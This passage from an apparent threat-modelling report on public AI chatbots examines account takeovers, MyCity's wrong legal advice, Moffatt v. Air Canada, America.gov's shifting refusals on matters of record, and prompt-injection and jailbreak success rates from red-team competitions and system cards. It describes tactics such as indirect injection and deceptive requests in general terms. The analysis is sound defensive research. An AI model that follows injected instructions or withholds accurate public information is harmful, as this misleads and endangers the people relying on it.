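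According to Meta's notice, two-factor authentication protected the people who had turned it on, but the owners of as many as 20,225 accounts had not. An operator can count an optional setting as protection for those who use it, but the threat model still has to describe what happens to everyone else.

Government services have equivalents of the password-reset link. A stranger who can change the bank account that receives a claimant's benefits can take the payments without the claimant's password. Similarly, if a service emails official certificates, as Diia.AI does, a stranger who can change the address on file can obtain them without the password.

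### Different checks for the same account

Many operators let customers access the same account through several channels. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, found that support systems checked identity differently in chat, by email and by telephone, and that some checks were inadequate. The research earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties within a few weekends.

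The bounties show that companies took the findings seriously, but they do not show how common the flaws are, because researchers look for systems that are likely to have them. For a threat model, the weakest route into an account determines how well it is protected. A shop might demand a code in its chat window but accept a postcode over the phone. Testing only the chat window would give a reassuring result and miss the weaker check on the phone line.

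When identity checks differ between channels, it is often because different teams run them. One team may run the website, another the inbox, and an outside supplier the phone system, each with its own rules for what counts as proof of identity. Requiring them all to use a single identity service would remove the differences, but a fault in that service would then affect every channel at once.

### When the flaw has nothing to do with the model

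An attacker may not need to talk to the assistant. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx of the security consultancy Security Research Labs (SRLabs), describes a review of a large organisation's AI assistant on the public internet. The researchers found that the organisation had left on a debugging setting, which shows developers detailed information when a program fails. On a public server, this setting exposed an administrator's login details and the system prompt to outsiders.

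The administrator's account gave access to every conversation and uploaded file. It also exposed access tokens, pieces of data that let software act for a person who has already signed in. At least one token could be used to look up profiles across the whole organisation, whose directory held millions of accounts for current and former employees. The researchers confirmed the access with one sample query and reported the problem, which the organisation has since fixed.

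None of these steps required a prompt, so better model training or an input guardrail would have made no difference. The flaws are old and well documented, and Rehme and colleagues write that each step required "essentially no skill".

SRLabs gives two reasons for expecting more such cases around AI assistants. Management wants the product quickly and focuses on what the model can do, so the servers around it get less scrutiny. Assistants also need access to documents, calendars and identity systems, so the credentials for all of these end up in one place. A mistake that might have exposed one website can then expose the systems connected to it. SRLabs sells security reviews, and evidence from a single organisation doesn't show how often this happens, but the explanation about credentials follows from how such assistants work.

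The administrator's account also allowed the researchers to change the assistant's persona and settings. An attacker with that access could rewrite the operator's instructions instead of persuading the model to ignore them, and would then control the assistant for every user. A team investigating strange answers should therefore check who has changed the configuration before assuming a new form of prompt injection.

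The diagram should include the administrative pages as well as the chat window, because an attacker could use either to reach users' data. For example, an outsider who got into GOV.UK Chat's staff console could read a year of users' questions without using the model.

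## Harms to customers, citizens and service providers

A threat model has to record who suffers each harm and whether it is reversible. For example, the Government Digital Service could lock an intruder out of GOV.UK Chat's staff console within minutes, but it could not undo the disclosure of conversations the intruder had already read.

| Harm | Who usually bears it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
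| Stolen money | The customer or the operator, depending on who covers the loss | Often, if someone stops or refunds the payment |
| Stolen account | The account's owner | Partly: the owner can get the account back, but the thief may have read everything in it |
| Exposed records | The people the records describe | No |
| Wrong advice on benefits, tax or housing | Whoever follows it, and sometimes a third person | Only if somebody notices in time |
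| Lost access to a service | People who depend on it | Access can return, but a missed deadline may be final |
| Discrimination | People whom the service answers worse or refuses more often | Later users can get better treatment, but earlier ones rarely get a second chance |
| Legal liability | The operator | Mostly, by paying |
| Damaged trust | The operator, and others who run similar services | Slowly |

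The operator bears most of the harms that money can repair, but other people bear most of those that can't be undone. For example, Meta could return the stolen Instagram accounts, but it couldn't restore the privacy of any messages the thieves had read. An operator that ranks threats by its own losses will probably give too much weight to lawsuits and too little to leaks.

Several of these harms can occur without an attacker. A model can give wrong advice in response to an honest question, and an update can cut people off from a service they were using. Such accidents belong in a threat model because they show what a manipulated answer could do. Accidental errors are untargeted, but an attacker can choose the false answer and, in a case like Bunq's, the person who receives it.

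### Why government services differ

A shopper who distrusts a shop's chatbot can buy elsewhere, but someone claiming housing support usually has to deal with one office, even if its service fails. That office may offer a phone line or paper form, but people who turn to a chatbot have often found those slow or confusing.

Governments also hold records that people would not willingly give to a shop. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) states that the city's MyCity portal could store a user's date of birth, address and Social Security number, and that people submitted 140,760 childcare applications through it. The portal also had a chatbot. The audit describes no link between the chatbot and the stored records, so someone who manipulated the chatbot would probably not have reached them, but connecting the two later would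 create a serious threat.

The third difference is that official answers carry authority. People reasonably assume that a government knows its own rules, so they have less reason to check its answer than one from a search engine. If the answer is wrong, they may also be penalised for acting on it, because the error does not change the law.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York launched the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners find out which rules applied to them. In 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it with questions an owner might ask. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot indicated that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with Section 8 vouchers, which provide federal rent assistance. It also told shops they could refuse cash, although a 2020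 city law forbids this, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

Nobody had manipulated the chatbot, but its answer on housing contradicted guidance that was easy to find on the city's own website. Quartz pointed out that, according to the site, landlords had been barred since 2008, with some exceptions, from rejecting tenants because their income came from rental assistance.

That answer could have harmed tenants who might never have heard of the chatbot. A landlord who wanted to refuse vouchers would have had official-looking support for doing so, and the tenant would have seen only the refusal. An attacker trying to harm voucher holders by poisoning the chatbot's sources would have struggled to plant a more effective answer. The tests show what the chatbot advised, but not how many landlords or employers followed the advice.

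Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot on the city's website, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that his chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an online map service that made mistakes in its early days and then improved. She may have been right about the technology, but later improvements would not help a tenant who had already lost a flat because of a wrong answer, a harm that is harder to reverse than a wrong turn.

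The city improved some answers, added a warning not to treat any of them as legal advice, and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. The warning was sensible, but it meant the city was advising business owners not to rely on its own guide to its rules.

The Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, published the audit on 30 December 2025. The auditors found that the chatbot was still inconsistent more than a year and a half after the first reports. When they asked about disposing of restaurant rubbish, it replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked the same question again.

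Small differences in wording also changed the chatbot's answers. It gave no useful answer to a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" changed the response. The auditors concluded that people with learning disabilities, or with English as a second language, might get worse service. A few examples can't establish how much worse, but they illustrate how a service can discriminate without using anyone's ethnicity or disability as an input. A guardrail that treats unusual phrasing as a sign of attack could have the same effect.

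The auditors and the city's technology office also disagreed about the numbers.

| Measure | Technology office | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Over 95% | 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025 |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% of all responses | 71.4% of users who gave a rating |

The accuracy figures differ because the office divided by the number of recorded prompts, while the auditors divided by the number of questions people asked. The office also left out answers it had marked as having room for improvement. The auditors' method is better here because a person whose question was left out still didn't get a good answer.

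Neither feedback figure is very useful. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but left only 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. Dividing 50 by 2,200 gives roughly the office's figure, but this counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors' 71.4% overstates dissatisfaction, because annoyed people are more likely to leave a rating.

Ratings probably miss the most dangerous errors, because a landlord who receives a confident and convenient false answer has no reason to complain. Users do notice refusals. In the city's own review, the chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 questions that it should have answered.

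The auditors recommended structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities. The office disagreed, saying it already did this, and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. Its weekly reports for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent responses, even though the auditors found them easily. If an attacker had altered some of the chatbot's answers that summer, those reports would probably not have revealed it.

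New York's next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that its beta test had ended. The stated reason was to save money, though the saving was tiny compared with a $12 billion budget gap. The wrong answers also contributed to the chatbot's removal, because a member of Mamdani's transition team had singled it out after seeing press reports about them.

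### Moffatt v. Air Canada

New York's chatbot gave advice that could have led to losses, and in a Canadian case a customer lost money by relying on a chatbot's advice and won compensation from the operator. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that the chatbot suggested he could apply for the discount after travelling, but Air Canada's staff later told him he could not.

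The chatbot had told Moffatt that he had 90 days from the date of the ticket to apply. According to the law firm Lerners, its answer also linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which contradicted it. Moffatt had not opened the link. He claimed about $880 Canadian, the difference between what he had paid and what he believed the bereavement fare to be.

The tribunal treated Moffatt's complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and made an inaccurate statement without taking reasonable care, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its chatbot's users this duty and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages,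 plus interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, read this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He rejected that argument and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* took its headline from the passage in which he rejected the argument.

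The link did not protect Air Canada either. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal thought a customer can't be expected to check one part of a company's website against another. The ruling matters for GOV.UK Chat and America.gov, which both offer such links. Links are still worth having, but Moffatt's case suggests that some users won't follow them and that an operator may not be able to blame those who don't.

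Lawyers often cite the case, but it has little formal weight because the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000 and its decisions do not bind the courts. A party can ask a judge to take a dispute away from the tribunal if it raises an issue important enough to need a precedent (Provincial Court of British Columbia, *Claims up to $5,000*). Nobody appears to have thought this dispute over a plane ticket refund was important enough. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal academics, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, but expected many similar cases to follow.

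Air Canada also relied on the terms of its contract with passengers, but the tribunal found this defence unproven because the airline had not filed the relevant parts. In the same discussion, Kelvin Low asked what those terms were and whether they would survive scrutiny if used against a consumer. Another company that filed its terms might win, or a court might refuse to enforce them.

The chatbot was probably not a language model, since Moffatt used it in the month ChatGPT was released. The tribunal's reasoning still largely applies to language models, because its findings concerned the airline's responsibility for its website. The case doesn't settle whether a company is responsible for an answer that a customer manipulated the chatbot into giving. The person who dictated the terms for buying a Tahoe for one dollar, for example, would have a hard time showing that he reasonably relied on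 them.

A citizen misled by a provincial or federal government's chatbot could not take the complaint to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which cannot hear claims against those governments, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act* page. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) that a man who lost disability benefits after following a federal employee's wrong advice could not recover them, because the law did not allow the payment. A similar claim based on a chatbot's wrong advice would probably fail too. People may therefore have the weakest remedy against governments, even though they have the most reason to trust a government's answers.

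### America.gov's changing answers

The White House opened its America.gov service on 29 September 2026. That morning, its answers to reporters contradicted President Donald Trump by stating that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election. While Trump was still speaking at the launch event, the service began declining to answer such questions, including whether he had been impeached, according to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026).

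The refusals came and went over the next day. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) and *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) recorded some of them.

| Time | What reporters received |
|---|---|
| Tuesday morning | Direct answers on the 2020 election and on grocery prices |
| Tuesday, during the launch event | Refusals on the election, impeachment and Trump's felony convictions |
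| Tuesday afternoon | A refusal on grocery prices |
| Tuesday evening | Answers to questions of this kind again |
| Wednesday, about 9.15 a.m. | Refusals for Lotz on the election, the Capitol attack and Barack Obama's birthplace, but an election answer for a colleague in Arkansas |
| Wednesday afternoon | Direct answers for Lotz again |

The chatbot's responses also varied by subject. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on Wednesday the chatbot would not discuss fraud in the 2020 election but still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever.

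Nobody has established the cause. Legum blames the Trump administration but offers only the change in answers as evidence. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal Office of Personnel Management, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A factual question on a charged subject might be close to the model's threshold for what is too political to answer, so chance would decide whether it answered. Gemini and Grok, the two models behind the service, may have different thresholds. The service also stores some answers for up to two hours and reuses them, so some users could receive an old answer while others receive a new one.

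Rumman Chowdhury, founding director of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, also thought chance was a possible explanation, but said the guardrails could be steering answers towards what the president or his party wanted. The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated", and the chatbot did not reveal its instructions when asked. Chance alone better explains why two colleagues got different answers on the same morning than why several outlets got refusals within hours of the launch. A settings change that rolled out unevenly would fit both observations, but so might stored answers combined with two different models.

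An operator may have good reasons to keep a benefits service out of party politics, but America.gov also refused questions about matters of official record, including the election result, which a citizen might fairly expect a government to confirm.

A threat model should include even legitimate changes by the operator, because one edit to a system prompt reaches every user. To an outside observer, such an edit can look the same as a supplier's update, an intruder's tampering or ordinary randomness. The operator can tell these apart only if it has recorded which instructions and model produced each answer.

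A threat model can cover harm caused by the operator without naming the operator as an attacker, which operators are unlikely to do when they write their own. The entry can describe an employee who makes an unauthorised change, an official who presses the team to suppress an accurate answer, or a well-meant rule that blocks too much. In all three cases, the person asking is harmed because the government withholds information without saying why. This will matter more from early 2027, when America.gov is due to handle applications such as Medicare enrolment, because an over-broad rule could then stop someone from applying.

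### Rating severity

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, and analysts usually rate it separately from likelihood. The ten-point scale on which ForcedLeak scored 9.4 rates technical properties of a flaw, such as how easily an attacker can reach it and how much data or control it yields. It doesn't account for whose records are exposed, although a leak could do more harm to someone fleeing a violent partner than to someone comparing kettles. A threat model therefore also needs to cover how many people a harm reaches, how vulnerable they are, whether anyone can reverse it, and how soon somebody would notice.

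| Case | Scale | Reversibility | Vulnerability | Ease of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPD's rude poem | One conversation, with a large audience | Nothing to reverse for the customer | Low | Immediate |
| Air Canada's fare advice | One known customer, perhaps others | Mostly reversed, after 15 months | A bereaved traveller | When he asked for the money |
| MyCity's voucher answer | Any tenant whose landlord relied on it | Poor for someone who lost a home | Tenants on low incomes | Poor, since tenants never saw it |
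| Instagram takeovers | Up to 20,225 people | Partial | Varied | Meta took 44 days |

Of the first three incidents, the poem got by far the most attention but did the least damage. Publicity is a poor measure of how much harm an incident does, except perhaps to the operator's reputation.

For wrong advice, a rough calculation shows how the considerations combine:

Total harm = *n* × *q* × *f* × *L* × *t*

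Here *n* is the number of questions a month, *q* the share that get a wrong answer, *f* the share of those answers that people act on, *L* the average loss that nobody later makes good, and *t* the number of months before someone corrects the problem. Scale affects *n*, reversibility and vulnerability mainly affect *L*, and ease of noticing affects *t*.

MyCity's users asked about 1,100 questions a month in the summer of 2025. Based on the auditors' accuracy range, between 80 and 170 of those would not have received an accurate answer. Some of these were presumably refusals, which can waste people's time but can't lead them to break the law. Nobody has published figures for *f* or *L*, so the total is unknown. The calculation still shows what to measure, and that halving the time to correction does as much good as halving the error rate.

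Total losses can hide the worst cases. If an analyst counts only the money, a thousand people who each lose $5 produce the same total as one person who loses $5,000 and then their home. It would be reasonable to set a minimum rating for any harm that is irreversible and falls on someone who can't absorb it, whatever the total.

An attacker can raise several of these factors at once. Someone who plants a false helpline number will choose a common question, make the answer convincing and try to keep anyone from noticing that it is false. An error rate measured on questions from honest users is therefore a poor guide to how severe the harm would be under attack.

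### Legal duties

An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to treat AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for such uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. They must stop any use that does not comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

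The General Services Administration, which runs America.gov, applies the label to the face-matching that Login.gov uses to verify identity. Its compliance plan requires extra testing, human review and continuous monitoring for that use. A chatbot that only answers questions probably falls below the threshold because it makes no decisions. This threshold is awkward because a chatbot can wrongly tell someone that she doesn't qualify. If she therefore never applies, she is no better off than if she had been formally refused, and she has no decision to appeal.

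The memorandum binds federal agencies, so it did not cover MyCity and does not cover a shop or a bank. A separate federal policy requires the language models that agencies use to be historically accurate and objective. A senior White House official told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for sellers were "pretty harsh", but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the administration has not reassessed models when evidence suggests that they fall short. The policy might not cover America.gov's refusals anyway, because a chatbot that declines to name the winner of an election has not stated anything false.

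The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by their purpose. For customer-service chatbots, it normally imposes only a transparency duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The provider must design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Such a rule would have helped the BMW customer in Canada who accepted a buy-back offer without knowing that a chatbot had made it.

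Systems count as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits, with exceptions for narrow or preparatory tasks. Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness are also high-risk, but a bank's assistant that only explains past spending would not be. High-risk systems need human oversight and must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Prompt injection fits that description fairly well. Before a public body first uses a high-risk system, it must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, including which groups the system might harm.

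The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and credit. Operators should therefore check which timetable is in force before making plans.

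## How often attacks succeed

A risk rating needs a likelihood as well as a severity. For a public chatbot, likelihood depends on how often people attack it and how often an attack works. In a web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and in a later pilot in the GOV.UK app, 641 people asked 2,670. The Government Digital Service (GDS) counted 508 jailbreak attempts across both pilots and reported that its guardrails had stopped them all.

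Attempts made up 508 of the 26,508 questions, or about 1.9%. The people asking had agreed to try an experimental tool, and some of them probably wanted to see whether it would misbehave. The share could easily be different among people who just want to know about childcare.

The success rate takes more work, because no successes in 508 attempts does not mean that the rate is zero. Suppose every attempt had the same probability *p* of succeeding and no attempt affected any other. The chance that all 508 would fail is then (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁸. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

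(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁸ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/508) ≈ 0.59%

If the true success rate were higher than about one in 170 attempts, the chance of seeing 508 failures in a row would be less than one in twenty. An operator whose log shows no successful attacks can closely approximate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts.

### What the pilots leave open

The calculation covers only the attempts that somebody noticed. In its account of the pilots, GDS did not explain how it recognised a jailbreak attempt. If the count came from the guardrail on users' questions, it would omit any questions that got past the guardrail, and those are the most likely to have succeeded. Ten unnoticed successes would put the true rate at 10 in 518, or 1.9%, more than three times the bound.

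Human reviewers might have caught some of these. For the web pilot, they scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs, about 4.5% of the total. But if ten jailbreaks had succeeded unnoticed, reviewers scoring a random sample of that size would have had a 63% chance of seeing none of them.

The attempts were probably not independent either. If someone pastes in the same well-known trick 30 times, the count rises by 30 but GDS learns very little about its defences. A fraudster can also study each refusal and change the next message, whereas a bored pilot user may give up after two refusals.

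Pooling the pilots also mixes models from different suppliers, because GDS had changed its supplier by the time of the app pilot. GDS did not publish how many of the 508 attempts came from each pilot. If attempts made up the same share of questions in both, the app pilot had only about 51, and the upper bound on the success rate for that newer version is 5.7%.

Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, can cover some of these gaps. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes an early exercise in which colleagues from across government tried to break the system. Later that year the Government Digital Service acknowledged that internal testing had produced jailbreaks, so the success rate against the early versions was above zero. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd of Effra, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, adds that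 the team carried out further red teaming with the AI Security Institute and Anthropic. None of these accounts gives the number of attacks tried, so a success rate cannot be calculated from them.

When the Government Digital Service officially launched Chat in May 2026, it reported more than 15,000 questions since the soft launch but gave no new count of attacks. At the pilots' rate, those questions would have included about 290 attempted attacks. One or two of these could have succeeded without contradicting the pilot data, and because the service only answers questions, each success would have meant a bad answer.

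### One attempt or five hundred

A success rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. If each attempt has the same probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in *n* = 500 attempts is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. This is why Willison distrusts even a filter that stops 99% of attempts. The pilots do not rule out a success rate of 0.5% for GOV.UK Chat, although at that rate GDS would have had only about an 8% chance of seeing no successes.

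| Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Attempts can multiply because one person automates the messages, or because thousands of people each try once or twice. With indirect injection, they can also multiply with the number of targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a 3% success rate, the attacker should expect about 30 victims. But copies of the same assistant reading the same email tend to respond alike, so the actual number may be closer to zero or to several hundred.

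The formula can also overstate how much repeated attempts help an attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for a hundred.

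The most likely explanation is that 4.7% is an average over easy and hard targets. Suppose attacks could never succeed in half of the test scenarios and succeeded 9.4% of the time in the other half. The average for a single attempt would still be 4.7%, but the rate would be 31% after ten attempts and could never rise above 50%. Any mix of easy and hard targets gives a lower success rate over repeated attempts than the formula gives when applied to the average rate.

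Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who works out why one attempt failed is more likely to succeed on the next. An operator can't tell from a single-attempt success rate which effect will be larger, so they have to measure success over repeated attempts directly.

### A competition to break 22 models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 anonymised leading models in 44 simulated deployments, including customer support, finance and healthcare. Each deployment had its own policy, simulated tools and a specific action the agent must not take, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. Automated judges assessed the attacks, and government experts heard appeals.

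Participants in the competition made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The results give three very different success rates, depending on what counts as one trial.

| One trial is | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| A submitted attack | About 3.4% |
| A user session | 12.7% |
| A forbidden behaviour on one model, over the whole competition | 100% |

All three figures are correct. Someone assessing the risk from casual users might want the 3.4%. But every model eventually did every forbidden thing, so anyone protecting a payment system from a large and motivated crowd should start from the 100%.

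The route mattered a good deal too. These are the rates per session:

| What the attack achieved | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Took a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produced forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| All attacks, including some not listed here | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks were most successful at causing disclosure and forbidden actions, the results that matter most for a service that can read accounts or take actions. However, participants chose their own methods and targets, so some of the difference may come from which scenarios they attacked and how skilled they were.

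The organisers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. One attack was enough to produce 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten attacks most models came close to 100%. These rates are high partly because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked. The rates therefore apply to an attacker who already has a stock of proven attacks, which is a reasonable assumption about a professional. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not part of the competition.

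More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and better at most tasks, but it did not resist attacks proportionally better. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late in the competition and warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, presumably because participants had practised for weeks by then.

Gray Swan has since run a competition on indirect injection regularly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it ran once in late 2025 and five times between January and August 2026, with scenarios in which a successful attack causes irreversible harm, such as stolen data or an unintended payment. A newer three-week bounty targets agent software that companies use in their products. Its results should be more useful to operators than attack success rates measured on simulated tools.

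### The same assistant under different rules

Nakash and colleagues also used their four runs of each forbidden airline request to measure repeated attempts. For a request that succeeded *c* times in *n* runs, they estimated the chance that *k* of those runs, picked at random, would include a success:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. When *k* is 4, the result is the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

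| Attacker's approach | One attempt | Two attempts | Four attempts | Four attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 42.5% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 89% |
| Planned deception | 70.0% | 79.2% | 85.0% | 99% |

Planned deception obtained 17 of the 20 forbidden actions within four attempts. As with Opus 4.5, repetition helped less than the formula predicts because some targets were much harder than others. The simulated attacker also started afresh each time, so a real one that learned from its failures might do better. The 85% success rate is imprecise because it is based on only 20 requests. If these were a random sample of all the requests a passenger might make, the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 95%.

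The attacker's skill mattered almost as much as its tactics. With GPT-4o as the airline's assistant, planned deception succeeded in 42.5% of runs when the smaller GPT-4o-mini carried out the attack and in 70% when GPT-4o did. A company that tests its service with a weaker attacking model could therefore underestimate how often attacks succeed.

The researchers also tested a shop, where the assistant had to verify a customer's identity before doing anything sensitive. Against GPT-4o, planned deception succeeded in 2.5% of runs, and in 6.7% of the 30 scenarios within four attempts. The corresponding rates for Qwen2.5 70B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were far higher, at 31.7% and 46.7%. Nakash and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that assistants fail even on simple rules. But the contrast between 70% at the airline and 2.5% at the shop, with the same model, is at least as useful.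 The shop's rule required a definite check, which the assistant had a tool to carry out, whereas many of the airline's rules left room for a lie.

### What developers report for current models

These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. The main public figures for newer models come from system cards, documents in which developers describe a model and report their tests of it.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI added to a system card on 3 August. The attacker was GPT-Red, a model OpenAI built to attack other models automatically. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's results for a later model, published on 7 October. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from Gray Swan's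 test and from Anthropic's tests of the model working in a web browser.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
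| Claude Opus 5 | Browser tasks, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The zero for Opus 5, like GOV.UK Chat's clean record, needs an upper bound. If the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of browser tasks, the 95% upper bound is about 2.3% of scenarios, which is still a very good result.

An operator who relies on the figures for direct injection could badly underestimate the risk from other kinds of attack. In Hashemi Rad and colleagues' simulated shop, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 36% of the tasks that used prepared stories and tactics. That is about 700 times its failure rate on direct injection in OpenAI's tests.

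The gap is partly due to the shop test's broader scoring, which also counted mishandled legitimate requests, but the tests probably measured different weaknesses too. Cross describes OpenAI's direct test of GPT-6 Sol as a test of the instruction hierarchy, under which a model should put the operator's instructions above the user's. A customer can lie about having a manager's approval without challenging that hierarchy, so the 36% figure is more relevant to a shop or a benefits office.

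Success rates also depend heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards around the model lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

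Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 covers coding, tool use, graphical interfaces and browsing. A support assistant that looks up orders is closest to the tool-use tests, but it has its own tools and policy, and it serves customers who may be lying. An operator can use a developer's figures to help choose between models, but not to predict how often attacks on its own service will succeed.

The meaning of a reported success rate can be unclear. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment, and reported a success rate of 1.4% with improved safeguards. That was the share of individual attacks that worked, and the share of environments in which at least one worked could be much higher. Gray Swan's 2.0% for Opus 5 is not comparable because it already accounts for 15 attempts.

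### What has improved

The strongest evidence of progress comes from running the same test on successive models. In Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1, released in September, as its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of indirect injection. If OpenAI used the same tests in August and October, the success rate of direct attacks on its models fell by four-fifths and that of indirect attacks by about a quarter.

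Safeguards outside the model have also helped. In the browser tests of Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, compared with 1.4% when the improved safeguards were added. VentureBeat reports that, with safeguards, the success rate of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment fell from 7.03% to 2.09%.

The effort an attack takes is another measure of progress. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* covers the AI Security Institute's first trends report, which drew on two years of testing. The institute's testers needed minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules and several hours for a later generation, but they bypassed every system they tested. A few hours of work is enough to deter a prankster, but it is little effort for someone who expects to steal thousands of accounts.

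Resistance to attacks has not improved steadily. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection. It also notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 reports comparable setbacks. An automatic model upgrade could therefore make an operator's system easier to attack.

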